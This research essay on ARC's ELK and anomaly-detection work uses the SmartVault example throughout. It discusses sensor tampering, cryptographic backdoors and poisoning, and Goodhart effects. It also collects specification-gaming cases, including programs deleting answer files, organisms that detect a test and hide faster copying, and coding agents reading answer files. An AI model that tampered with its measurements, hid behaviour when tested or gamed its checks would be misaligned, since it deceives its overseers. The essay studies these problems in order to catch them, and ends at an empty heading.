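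Other approaches besides anomaly detection also need an efficient way to recognise tampering. The training strategies proposed for ELK all try to give honest answers a low loss, but if no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, gradient descent can't produce a reporter that does. People who study the network's internals might likewise understand each operation and still be unable to tell whether a plan looks good because of tampering. ARC would then have to rely on something else about tampering, for example that robust sensors are hard to fool by accident.

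One commenter on the essay thought that the Fermat test showed a lack of ability rather than an alignment problem. If the training data contains no Carmichael numbers, the system can't learn about them, just as it couldn't learn about an unknown form of interference that had never affected its data. Christiano agreed that a system won't deliberately exploit interference it can't predict. He was concerned about cases where the system correctly predicts that the sensor readings will look good, using the same reasoning it learned in training. It can then search through candidate plans until one looks good, as the program does with numbers.

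The commenter still doubted that a model of the world could be so opaque. A physical simulation works through the events that lead to the sensor readings, so good enough tools should be able to find the tampering among them. For the tampering to stay hidden, the predictor would have to work in a stranger way, perhaps through a collection of specialised heuristics that never distinguishes this kind of tampering from no tampering but still detects many other kinds. The commenter suspected that this might be provably impossible for any sufficiently capable model. Christiano also found such a model bizarre and thought it should be possible to settle whether one could exist. If it couldn't be ruled out, he said, it would be a different source of misalignment from the kind he normally worries about.

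The doubt is reasonable for a predictor that tracks the burglar, the arm and the photograph moment by moment. It is weaker for a predictor that uses shortcuts to predict some of the footage, like the net with an arrow directly from property X to the camera. Number theory is very different from burglary, but the Fermat test shows that a calculation can get a result exactly right without identifying the structure that produces it.

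### Backdoors

Security researchers study a version of the problem in which somebody hides the second mechanism on purpose. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently only on inputs that contain a certain trigger. Christiano recommends backdoors as a test for anomaly detection, because a backdoored model clearly has two mechanisms and researchers can easily check whether a method has found the right one.

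*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a hidden backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Inputs that carry a valid signature trigger the backdoor. Someone who can only try out inputs has no realistic chance of finding one that does, so they can't tell the altered model from the original. For certain training methods based on random features, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the architecture, weights and training data. The attacker uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. These results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are not of this kind.

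A model can compute the fact that triggers its backdoor even when the backdoor is undetectable. In the signature construction, the model has to check the signature before responding to it, so on a triggered input it computes that the signature is valid. The observer, however, can't find the trigger by trying inputs. The owner of the vault has an easier task, since they already have the suspicious plan and only need to determine whether it works by tampering. Christiano similarly expects that recognising a triggered input should be radically easier than finding out whether a model has a backdoor at all.

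*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses this easier task mathematically. The attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees the model and the input, but must choose a detection method before the attacker knows the trigger, so the defender cannot memorise it. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but becomes impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation.

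Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently learn more from reading the code than from running it. Most cryptographers believe that this is possible for any program. If they are right, no efficient detection method will work on every model, which rules out the more ambitious of Benton's two possibilities but not the other. Each backdoored model still has a very simple distinguisher, which compares the input with the trigger, but the trigger is hard to find.

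In the comments on his anomaly detection essay, Christiano had already considered an obfuscated circuit that outputs 1 if either of two conditions holds. Someone who can undo the obfuscation can see which condition was responsible. The information needed to undo it is no longer than the circuit, because the circuit has to contain the secret key in some form. The case therefore fits a slightly stronger conjecture that also interests him, that a distinguisher always exists and takes roughly as many bits to specify as the model. If so, a training process powerful enough to find the model might also be able to find the distinguisher. An attacker who plants a backdoor knows the key but has no reason to share it. If the mechanism arises in ordinary training, there is no attacker, and someone would still have to recover whatever serves as the key.

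### Explaining a model while it trains

ARC has since put most of its effort into the explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. Using the structure can make the probability of rare events much easier to estimate. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating the three conditions separately and multiplying would take only about three million. An explanation of this sort might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, but it would be processed by another algorithm.

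In 2025 the plan still included anomaly detection, but only in a footnote. Developers would build a catastrophe detector that the model could fool only deliberately. In the vault example, that means cameras that can't be fooled by accident. The developers would explain why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, and flag any case where it reports none for an unusual reason. Training would then penalise the model for both flagged cases and detected catastrophes.

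By 2026 anomaly detection had become optional. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the ARC researcher Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, writes that he can't begin to describe how it would work and doesn't have the sense that anyone else at ARC could spell it out. He says that nobody has made it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner", though many of his colleagues are optimistic. If it did work, he thinks it could tell a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone hacked the cameras.

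Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His earlier 20% estimate was for a different question, whether mechanisms are distinguishable at all. He still believes that explanations would help developers define losses in terms of what causes the observations, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanation is probably the harder part.

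ARC now wants to watch models as they train because of obfuscation. Based on arguments from cryptography, Winer thinks it would be completely infeasible to extract everything a model has learned from its finished weights. But it may be possible to record each piece of structure as training adds it. If a model learned a scientific fact that people don't know and used it in a harmful plan, the record would already contain that fact, and an estimate of the danger could account for it. In the 2025 version of the proposal, building the explanation takes about as long as training the model, so it would roughly double the cost. It is still unclear how to recognise and record structure, and Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

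## Luck, directed search and the predictor's errors

The owner of the vault can easily count how many plans the search tried, but it is hard to find out how a predictor reached its prediction. A long search might look suspicious because it had many chances to stumble on a trick, and a short one because the proposer seems to have had some idea where to look. Both suspicions are partly justified, and a few invented rates show how much.

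### Tampering by chance

Suppose the proposer suggests plans at random. Each plan has a probability *h* of succeeding honestly, so that the diamond is safe and the footage shows it, and a probability *t* of succeeding by tampering. The predictor makes no mistakes for now, and the search stops at the first plan that succeeds in either way. To end in tampering on try *k*, the search must fail *k* − 1 times and then hit a tampering plan, which has probability (1 − *h* − *t*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *t*. Adding this up over every possible *k* gives

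*t* / (*t* + *h*)

Failed plans don't change the relative odds of the two kinds of success, so a search that stops after ten million tries is no more likely to have found a trick than one that stops after ten.

If *h* is one in a million and *t* is one in a billion, the search ends in tampering about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose burglars become more skilled and *h* falls to one in ten billion. Covering a lens is as easy as before, so *t* stays the same, but the chance of tampering rises to 10/11, or about 91%, even though the sensors and the search haven't changed. The Alignment Research Center similarly worries that where tampering is easier than the real task, developers who keep improving their measurements may see their AI systems work well for a long time before those systems abruptly disempower humanity.

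The length of the search matters if the owner doesn't know *h*, because it is evidence of how hard the task is. Suppose the owner thinks the easy and hard versions are equally likely. If the search stops after a million tries, which is typical of the easy version, the chance of tampering is about 0.4%. If it stops after ten million, the chance is about 87%, because the easy version would very probably have succeeded sooner.

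The formula also depends on stopping at the first success. The SmartVault's search instead keeps the plan with the highest score. An honest defence may leave signs on camera, like the cage that blocked part of the view, while a photograph can look perfect. If every tampering plan outscores every honest one, the search ends in tampering whenever it has tried at least one tampering plan. Even with the easy task, the chance of having tried one is 0.1% after a million tries and about 63% after a billion. An owner who fears accidental tampering therefore has some reason to accept the first plan that is good enough.

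### What a quick success shows

Suppose the owner finds the photograph in front of the lens and learns from the records that the search found this plan in fewer than 100,000 tries. If *t* is one in a billion, a random proposer has only about a 0.0001 probability of finding a tampering plan in that many tries, while a proposer that suggests tampering once in a thousand tries is almost certain to find one.

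If the owner initially thought there was a 1% chance that the proposer was directed in this way, the odds were 1 to 99. The discovery is about 10,000 times as likely with a directed proposer, so the odds become about 101 to 1, and the owner should now be about 99% sure that the proposer is directed.

That figure depends on the owner's prior. With a prior of one in a million, the same discovery raises the probability to only about 1%. The owner must also count the searches that found nothing. Ten thousand random searches of this length make a billion tries in total, so there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a tampering plan. It would be a mistake to treat that search as the only one run.

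The owner also needs some idea of how large *t* is. Measuring it directly requires a way to recognise tampering, but the owner can find an upper bound without one by measuring how often random plans get good footage for any reason. That rate is *h* + *t*, so *t* can't be larger.

Even at 99%, the owner has learned only that the proposer suggests tampering far more often than chance would. Suppose there are a hundred possible commands at each step, and every plan that covers the lens begins with the same three. A random plan has a one in 100³, or one in a million, chance of beginning that way. A proposer that always begins with those three commands and picks the rest at random is therefore a million times as likely to suggest tampering, so it does so once in a thousand tries instead of once in a billion. This is the directed proposer from the calculation. It differs from a random proposer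 only in its fixed opening, and it has no state that represents a lens or a missing diamond.

Something had to select those three commands, and training could have done it by reinforcing whatever beginnings had scored well, much as artificial evolution has produced circuits that exploit physical quirks nobody designed them to use. A billion random tries in training would probably have been enough to find the trick once. A quick success today may therefore result from a slow search during training, and an owner asking whether luck could explain it has to count those tries too.

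The habit is still worth finding. In an online discussion about supervising AI systems more capable than people, one participant imagined a large search that finds an action which looks good but isn't, and a second system that learns to reproduce the action with far less computation. The second system must have learned some facts about the action to find it with so little computation, and an overseer who had the same facts might be able to see that the action is bad. The three opening commands are a fact of this sort. They would let an owner pick out suspicious plans, but someone would still have to work out what is wrong with those plans, because the commands themselves don't refer to a camera.

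### Tampering only on purpose

Christiano has tried to get some safety from the difference between luck and directed search. In the Alignment Research Center's essay on distinguishing mechanisms, he starts with the more ambitious idea of making tampering harder than the task itself, which would keep *t* below *h*. Developers would deploy many redundant sensors and, with help from AI systems, study how attackers could compromise them. He thinks it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion succeeding today without leaving a trace. The sensors would only have to let people judge whether a given record might be the result of tampering, not establish what happened. People could set a very conservative standard and reject anything avoidably odd.

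He worries about relying on this, partly because a lot depends on what the predictor has learned to treat as a sensor reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a datacentre, any successful robot rebellion could erase the evidence afterwards, however good the cameras were. He also finds it frightening to imagine a world where the most capable AI systems all in some sense "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power stops them.

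The less demanding plan relies on the proposer. The first step is to harden the sensors until nobody can tamper with them without "trying". The second is to argue that a proposer that is trying to tamper can tell tampering from honest work, even if the predictor can't.

Making random tampering rare doesn't complete the first step. Any proposer that suggests coherent plans is better at getting things done than a random one, so it will also tamper more often. Suppose such a proposer raises both rates a thousandfold, so that with the easy task *h* is one in a thousand and *t* is one in a million. The chance that the first success is tampering remains 0.1%, but the chance of finding a tampering plan within 100,000 tries rises to about 10%. If this proposer is the alternative to a directed one, finding a tampering plan raises the owner's probability that the proposer is directed from 1% to only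 about 10%. Christiano hopes that developers can harden the sensors enough that a generally competent proposer won't defeat them unless something is specifically aiming at that. They can't reduce *t* to zero, since a plan can always involve building another agent that does the tampering.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes a design that could help with the first step. Developers hold some sensors back from the planner but not from the predictor. The planner has an incentive to tamper with the sensors it is scored on but not to fool the others, so a mismatch between the two sets of predicted readings is evidence of tampering. Suppose that only one tampering plan in a thousand also fools the held-back sensors. In the hard case, rejecting every mismatch and continuing the search would cut the chance of tampering from 91% to about 1%. The essay warns that the planner may find and tamper with all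 of the sensors anyway. A plan that replaces everything on a shared cable would tamper with all of them without singling any out. And if the proposer learns from each rejection, the held-back sensors gradually become part of what it is scored on.

Christiano considers the second step the main obstacle because he doubts that a proposer has to distinguish the mechanisms. The proposer that always begins with the same three commands seems to support his doubt. It has no way to tell tampering from honest work, even though its tampering isn't accidental in any statistical sense.

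He still doesn't dismiss the step, partly because the Fermat test is hard to adapt to a proposer. One likely reason is that the usual methods for producing composites that pass the test multiply chosen primes together, so they start from known factors. The habit of three commands may not be a very threatening counterexample either. It works only because all the tricks happen to begin the same way, and a small change to the actuators would break it. A proposer that kept finding ways to tamper as the developers changed the building would need something more general, which might well include a way to recognise tampering. The second step has to show whether it must include one.

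Christiano had made a related point about people in the discussion of supervision. He said that overseers who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they found an action by chance or ran a really powerful search. He called such searches "scary for the same reason". With those exceptions, his remark fits the rates above quite well, since a lucky guess and a huge random search are the two ways to find a trick without any direction.

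The person Christiano was talking to offered a case that doesn't fit either exception well. Suppose someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries various defences, and one of them happens to make the detector wrongly report no attack. The person sees that it worked and does a lot more of it. The first success is luck, but the later ones are deliberate, and the person still doesn't understand why the detector reports no attack. Christiano had already granted that people sometimes expect an action to go well only because similar actions went well before. He thought this reasoning was too important to give up, and accepted that it brings the same risks. A person who reasons this way is in much the same position as the proposer with its three commands.

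Developers could avoid powerful searches for plans that nobody can understand. Christiano and colleagues consider this option but worry that such searches may be very effective, in which case somebody will probably run them despite the risk.

If the second step fails, the essay's remaining suggestion is to check directly that the AI system understands what is going on. Developers would define knowledge so that the dangerous systems count as knowing that they are disempowering people, and design methods that catch any tampering a system knows about. They would then have to verify that the system understands its situation well enough for those methods to apply, for instance by monitoring how hard it is for the system to answer questions about what is happening. Christiano describes this as a vague catch-all, but it would at least test the system's knowledge instead of inferring it from the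 system's success.

### Plans that fool the predictor

So far we have assumed that the predictor makes no mistakes. A real predictor will sometimes predict that the camera will show a diamond when it will actually show an empty pedestal, and a search for high scores is good at finding those cases.

Decision analysts call a general version of this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* repeats the example from the paper that introduced the term, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Someone makes an unbiased estimate of each option's value, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With thirty worthless options the figure is about 2, and with a million it is nearly 5. Smith and Winkler (2007), who wrote that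 paper, note in a correction to their figures that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart.

When someone chooses an option because it looks good, a naive estimate of its value will be too high, as Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*. The option may still be a good choice. The winner's curse at auctions is similar. If several builders misjudge the cost of a job, the one who bids lowest has probably underestimated it.

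In the vault example, a plan's value is the score the real footage would get, and its error is the predicted score minus that value. If value and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, error accounts for half of the winning plan's expected excess score. If the winner is predicted to score 4 units above average, then on average 2 of those units come from value and 2 from error, because the two are equally likely to be large. Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) works this out for an imaginary programme of medical trials and points out that the same 50% discount applies to every result. The best result loses the most because its excess is the largest. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the value, value accounts for only 10% of the expected excess.

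Neyman also mixes a thousand precise trials with a thousand noisy ones. The treatments in the two groups are equally good on average, but nearly all of the top results come from the noisy group. The vault has a similar mixture, because the predictor is presumably more reliable about familiar plans than about strange ones, such as four hundred commands that nobody has tried together. If the error for familiar plans is as variable as their value, and the error for strange plans has three times that standard deviation, then a strange plan is about 44 times as likely as a familiar one to have a predicted score of 4 or more. But a strange plan with a predicted score of exactly 4 has an expected value of only 0.4, compared with 2 for a familiar plan with the same score. A search that chooses plans by predicted score alone will therefore keep choosing the plans whose scores are least reliable.

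The 50% figure can mislead when extreme values are common. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* compares normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones, in which very large values are much more common. If value and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, each still makes up half of the winning score on average, but a typical winning score is almost all value or almost all error, with even odds. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the search ends up selecting only for error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in this case the expected value of a plan with an extreme score falls back to that of a plan picked without selection. With light-tailed, independent error and no upper limit on value, the expected value keeps rising as selection gets stronger. They also tested two models trained to score text as people would, and the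 scores looked mostly light-tailed.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that independence is implausible. Smiling faces normally mean happy people, but in a world with far more lifelike figures than people, they mean nothing of the kind. That is a fair criticism of the model, though the example is about sensors that mislead and not about a predictor that errs. Predictors can have dependent errors too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, find that with normal distributions, and a value that varies more than the error, the value's share of a very high score is

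(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive if they tend to be high together. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the share is 80% if the two are independent and about 71% if *c* is 1. In another of their examples, a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the value is smallest, and selecting for high scores then drives the value down to its minimum. A predictor that was most mistaken about the plans with the worst footage could have this problem.

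Searching more thoroughly doesn't correct the predictor's errors. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper about planning in organisations, gives a bound on how much those errors matter. If the predictor is never wrong by more than ε about any plan, and the search finds a plan within δ of the highest predicted score, then the chosen plan is at most 2ε + δ worse than the best one available. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, it could be up to 0.11 worse. A better search reduces δ but doesn't change ε. The paper adds that a limit on the error for every untried option is a demanding assumption, which a low average error in testing doesn't justify.

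The vault's scores run from 0 to 1, so no single error can be very large. The danger is a plan that gets 0.99 because the predictor wrongly predicts that the door will hold. The plan doesn't tamper with the sensors, so when the system carries it out, the camera shows a forced lock and an empty pedestal. The argument from success to knowledge requires a prediction that came true, so it doesn't apply to such a plan. Asking the predictor wouldn't help either, since even a perfectly honest answer would be that the diamond will be safe.

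Mistakes like this can easily outnumber tampering. If one random plan in a hundred million gets a high score by mistake in the hard task, and the search stops at its first apparent success, then about 90% of the plans returned are mistakes, 9% tamper with the camera and only 1% protect the diamond. But every mistake shows up on camera, so the developers can add it to the training data. If they cut the rate of mistakes to one in a hundred billion, about 1% of the plans returned are mistakes, 9% are honest and 90% tamper with the camera. The developers have no errors to correct in the plans that tamper, because the footage matches the prediction.

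## Selection that exploited facts it never represented

A search can avoid a predictor's errors by carrying out each candidate for real instead of predicting its result, then measuring what happens and keeping whatever scores best. Researchers have run searches like this for decades, and some of the winning candidates scored well because of a fact that nothing in the search represented. How strongly these cases count against the argument about the vault depends on how much trying a plan differs from predicting what it will do.

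### A chip with cells that led nowhere

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on breeding, to configure part of a chip. The part had 100 cells, each able to do a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set what the cells did and how they connected. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, ideally by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. This would have been easy with a clock, but the circuit had none. Its cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts a tenth of a millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible.

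The algorithm began with fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, fed the circuit ten half-second tones and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating strings, favoring high scorers. None of the first fifty circuits showed any ability at the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task without visible error.

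Thompson then looked for the cells that affected the circuit's performance. He traced the wires and found that only about half of the cells had any path to the output. He also had a program pick cells at random, fix each at a constant value and measure the score again, releasing the cell if the score had dropped. This procedure is much the same as the removal test for exploited harms, run on real hardware. It identified 32 cells that mattered, including some with no path to the output. One of these sent its result to no other cell, yet fixing it severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

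No part of the search represented this stray influence. The strings listed cell settings, and the algorithm stored only strings and their scores. It ran about 250,000 trials, fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations, and each trial returned a single number. Thompson writes that evolution "does not 'know'" that the chip's designers meant it for digital logic. Christiano and colleagues also put the word in quotation marks.

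He also loaded the final population into a different region of the chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score there, and evolution took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. So the circuit relied on the properties of its own patch of silicon and could not adjust when they changed. Selection adjusted by producing different circuits on different silicon, and in that sense it tracked those properties implicitly.

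### An oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own. Layzell gave the search ten transistors, a board of programmable switches to connect them, and a target of 25,000 cycles per second. He confirmed in preliminary runs that transistor networks hardly ever oscillate by chance, so he rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

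Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits gave only a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and those signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board worked as an aerial. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high until the hand moved away or the person was earthed, which confirmed how sensitive the inputs were.

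The radio is much like the photograph trick. An instrument measured the output's frequency and gave a reading that an oscillator might have produced, but the oscillation came from a machine across the room. The score had no term for the signal's source, just as the vault's score has no term for the diamond.

Some of Layzell's other circuits depended on things nobody would have thought to list. Some evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used a path to ground through the oscilloscope measuring them, and they stopped working without it.

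### Fooling the marker

Programs can evolve in the same way as circuits, and some have tampered with their own scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers, including several about a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, but people who inspected the programs found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, which made the scoring function give full marks to it and all its peers. That program needed an instruction that deleted the files, but it didn't need to represent how the deletion would affect the scores, and its peers needed neither.

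In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements to train simulated robots without writing down a goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that a person compared two short clips at a time and picked the one closer to what they wanted. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, adjusted the robot's behaviour to earn more reward. To learn a backflip, the robot practised for about 70 hours, while the person made about 900 choices in under an hour.

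In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between it and the camera, so that the robot only appeared to be grasping the object. The developers responded by adding thick white lines to the scene to make it easier for the judges to estimate depth.

Nothing here had to represent the judges' trouble with depth. Clips with the hand in the right place looked like successful grasps, so people would prefer them, the reward model would learn to score them highly, and training would reinforce whatever movements led there. The reward model did nearly all the scoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions. The SmartVault's score comes from a similar model, but that model scores predicted footage, whereas the robot's reward model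 scored the results of movements the robot had made.

### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for the reason why something works when no one involved has grasped it. One of his examples is a newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. This helps the cuckoo because the other chicks would compete with it for the foster parents' attention. The hatchling surely doesn't know this, and no earlier cuckoo needed to know it either. Hatchlings that got rid of their rivals tended to survive and pass on the behaviour. On Dennett's account, natural selection favoured the behaviour for this reason without anything representing the reason.

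Dennett also thinks we can only fully understand natural selection by treating it as if it were an agent, Mother Nature, with beliefs and desires. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) agrees that a purely physical description would miss real patterns, but objects that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation, because she simply does what she "desires" to do.

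The objection fits Thompson's chip well. The scoring rule and the physics of the silicon explain why the winning circuit won, without any belief about stray coupling. Nor could the algorithm have been wrong about the coupling, because a circuit that relied on coupling that wasn't there would have scored badly when tested. The vault's search can be wrong in this way when it picks a plan whose outcome the predictor gets wrong, and we have to mention the predictor's error to explain that choice.

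### Trying a plan and predicting it

A defender of the argument from success to knowledge can therefore accept all of these cases. In each, the search tested its candidates on something that already contained the missing fact, whether that was the coupling in the silicon, the radio signals in the laboratory, or the judges' poor sense of depth. The search only had to keep what scored well. The vault's search, however, chooses the photograph plan before carrying it out, so whatever gave that plan a higher score than a failed one must have come from the predictor.

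*The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) draws nearly the same contrast between kinds of animal, arranging them as the floors of a tower. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) summarises the lowest floor as belonging to Darwinian creatures, which adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that work, which is effective as long as an early mistake doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can reject a bad action without performing it, because they can test it in some kind of inner environment. Dennett argues that this inner environment must contain a lot of information about the outer one for such preselection to be worth having.

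Layzell's experiments give this some support. His real circuits oscillated, but a simulation of them did not, even though it included all the stray capacitance expected in them. A search that relied on that simulation to predict how circuits behave would have rejected good oscillators. Bird and Layzell argue that evolving the radio in simulation would be practically impossible, because a programmer has to decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect the circuit. In this case, the programmer would have had to include radio waves in the simulation.

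However, the circuits that needed the oscilloscope show how little a predictor might have to contain. When a simulation included a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked. So a predictor can get the right result from a resistance to ground, without anything that identifies it as the measuring instrument. An engineer would want to know about the instrument, and anyone who knows what is on the bench can easily tell that the resistance represents it, but the predictor's calculation doesn't include that connection.

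The defender's reply therefore establishes only step 5 of the argument, that information about the exploited fact must reach the choice through the predictor. Dennett's claim is also about information, and he warns against imagining the inner environment as a replica of the world. Neither the reply nor Dennett's claim establishes step 6, that the predictor has computed the fact in a form that a reporter could translate.

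Another of the anecdotes shows that a search with a predictor is still a kind of trial and error. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He tested the candidates in a simulator, which gave high scores for low forces on the aircraft and its pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. In the simulator, however, a force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, so the software could get a perfect score by braking with enormous force.

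With a real aircraft this would have been a disaster, so the prediction was false and premise 3 of the argument excludes the case. But a planner's search always partly tests its predictor, and this search exploited a quirk of its simulator just as blindly as Thompson's exploited a quirk of the silicon. The later steps of the calculation used a force of zero, which did not reveal the overflow.

The vault's predictor was also shaped by trial and error during training. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, says that some creatures fall between those that try things blindly and those that test hypotheses offline, and a predictor that relies on shortcuts seems to belong among them. If its training included covered lenses, the missing fact may have shaped the predictor then, so the defender's reply is strongest for plans that differ from anything in training.

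### When the trick survives as a habit

The reply assumes that the missing fact comes from either a trial or a predictor. A policy trained by trial and error may use neither when it acts, because it no longer runs trials and goes directly from observation to action.

Lehman and colleagues describe such a policy from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched through possible moves. One was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output a move, in an encoding that allowed extremely distant squares. Evolution favoured networks that played such a square right away, because they won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

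The network's input was the board, which contains no information about how the opponent stores it. Before its first move, the network couldn't have distinguished an opponent that was about to crash from one that stored a short list of moves and would keep playing. Yet the move won because of how the opponent used memory. That memory use had affected which networks survived earlier games, but the only trace left was a strange opening move. A reporter with perfect access to the network would have found nothing about memory to report, although a record of those earlier games might have shown the crashes.

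A similar policy could run the vault. If people had rewarded it for good footage over thousands of burglaries, it might raise the photograph at the sound of a breaking window, with no internal state representing the lens or the diamond. The defender can fairly answer that the argument was only about systems that predict before they act. But an owner can't tell which kind of system is running the vault just from seeing the arm go up, and a learned proposer can have such habits even inside a system that does predict.

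Changing the surroundings can help to tell them apart. In Dennett's favourite experiment of this sort, Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. In a dam, the sound of running water means a leak, and covering its source is a good repair. The beavers responded to the sound even when there was no leak. Dennett compares control systems like this to spies who each know only as much as their part of the mission requires, an arrangement that works very well as long as the environment stays regular.

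The robot hand could be tested the same way. If someone moved the camera to one side, a fixed habit would put the hand where it had always gone, and the gap between hand and object would be visible. A policy that moved the hand to block the new line of sight would have to be sensitive to the camera's position. That wouldn't prove that it had computed anything about cameras, since the cricket also adjusts when the male moves, but a policy that coped with many such changes would need more than a fixed habit. The same check applies to language models that exploit flaws in their tests, although their ability to reason before they act complicates it.

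Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Such an organism has to register the inputs in some way, so an observer might find a state in it that correlates with being tested.

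Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could copy faster afterwards. It followed the same rule during the test and outside it, so it had no state that an observer could have translated as "this is a test". Ofria eventually solved the problem without relying on such a state, by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

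## What experiments on trained models show

Language models leave more evidence of how they chose an action than a circuit or a robot hand does. Many write out their reasoning before they act, they can answer questions afterwards, and researchers can record and alter the activity inside them. They also exploit flaws in their tests often enough for researchers to study the behavior. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing the task the score is supposed to measure.

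### What would count as evidence

Suppose a coding agent passes its tests by reading a file of correct answers that someone left accessible. If its written reasoning mentions the file before the agent opens it, that is good evidence that the agent computed the fact it exploited. If the reasoning never mentions the file, that is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the agent may have used the file without writing about it. The agent may also write out a derivation to fit an answer it already has. To test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning short, add mistakes to it or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these methods, cites evidence that a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still omit key factors.

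The agent might also admit the exploit when asked. But by then the exploit is in the transcript, and the agent can recognise it much as any other reader could. Its answer shows that it knows what cheating looks like, but it may not have used that knowledge when it chose the exploit.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a network's internal activity. It can detect information that the model never writes down, but it may learn something that merely correlates with the exploit, such as the words the model is writing. Even a correct reading doesn't show that later steps used the information, so a probe alone can't establish that the model computed the fact.

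Researchers can test for such use by changing the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes. They have to compare the result with the effect of random changes, since any large enough disturbance will alter what a model does. A negative result can also mislead, because the network may hold the same information in a second place, just as a plan with both a replay and a fake diamond still works if one of them is removed.

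The agent's success depends on where the answer file is and what it contains, but many experiments measure only whether the model represents a separate fact, whether the user would approve.

### Exploits written in code

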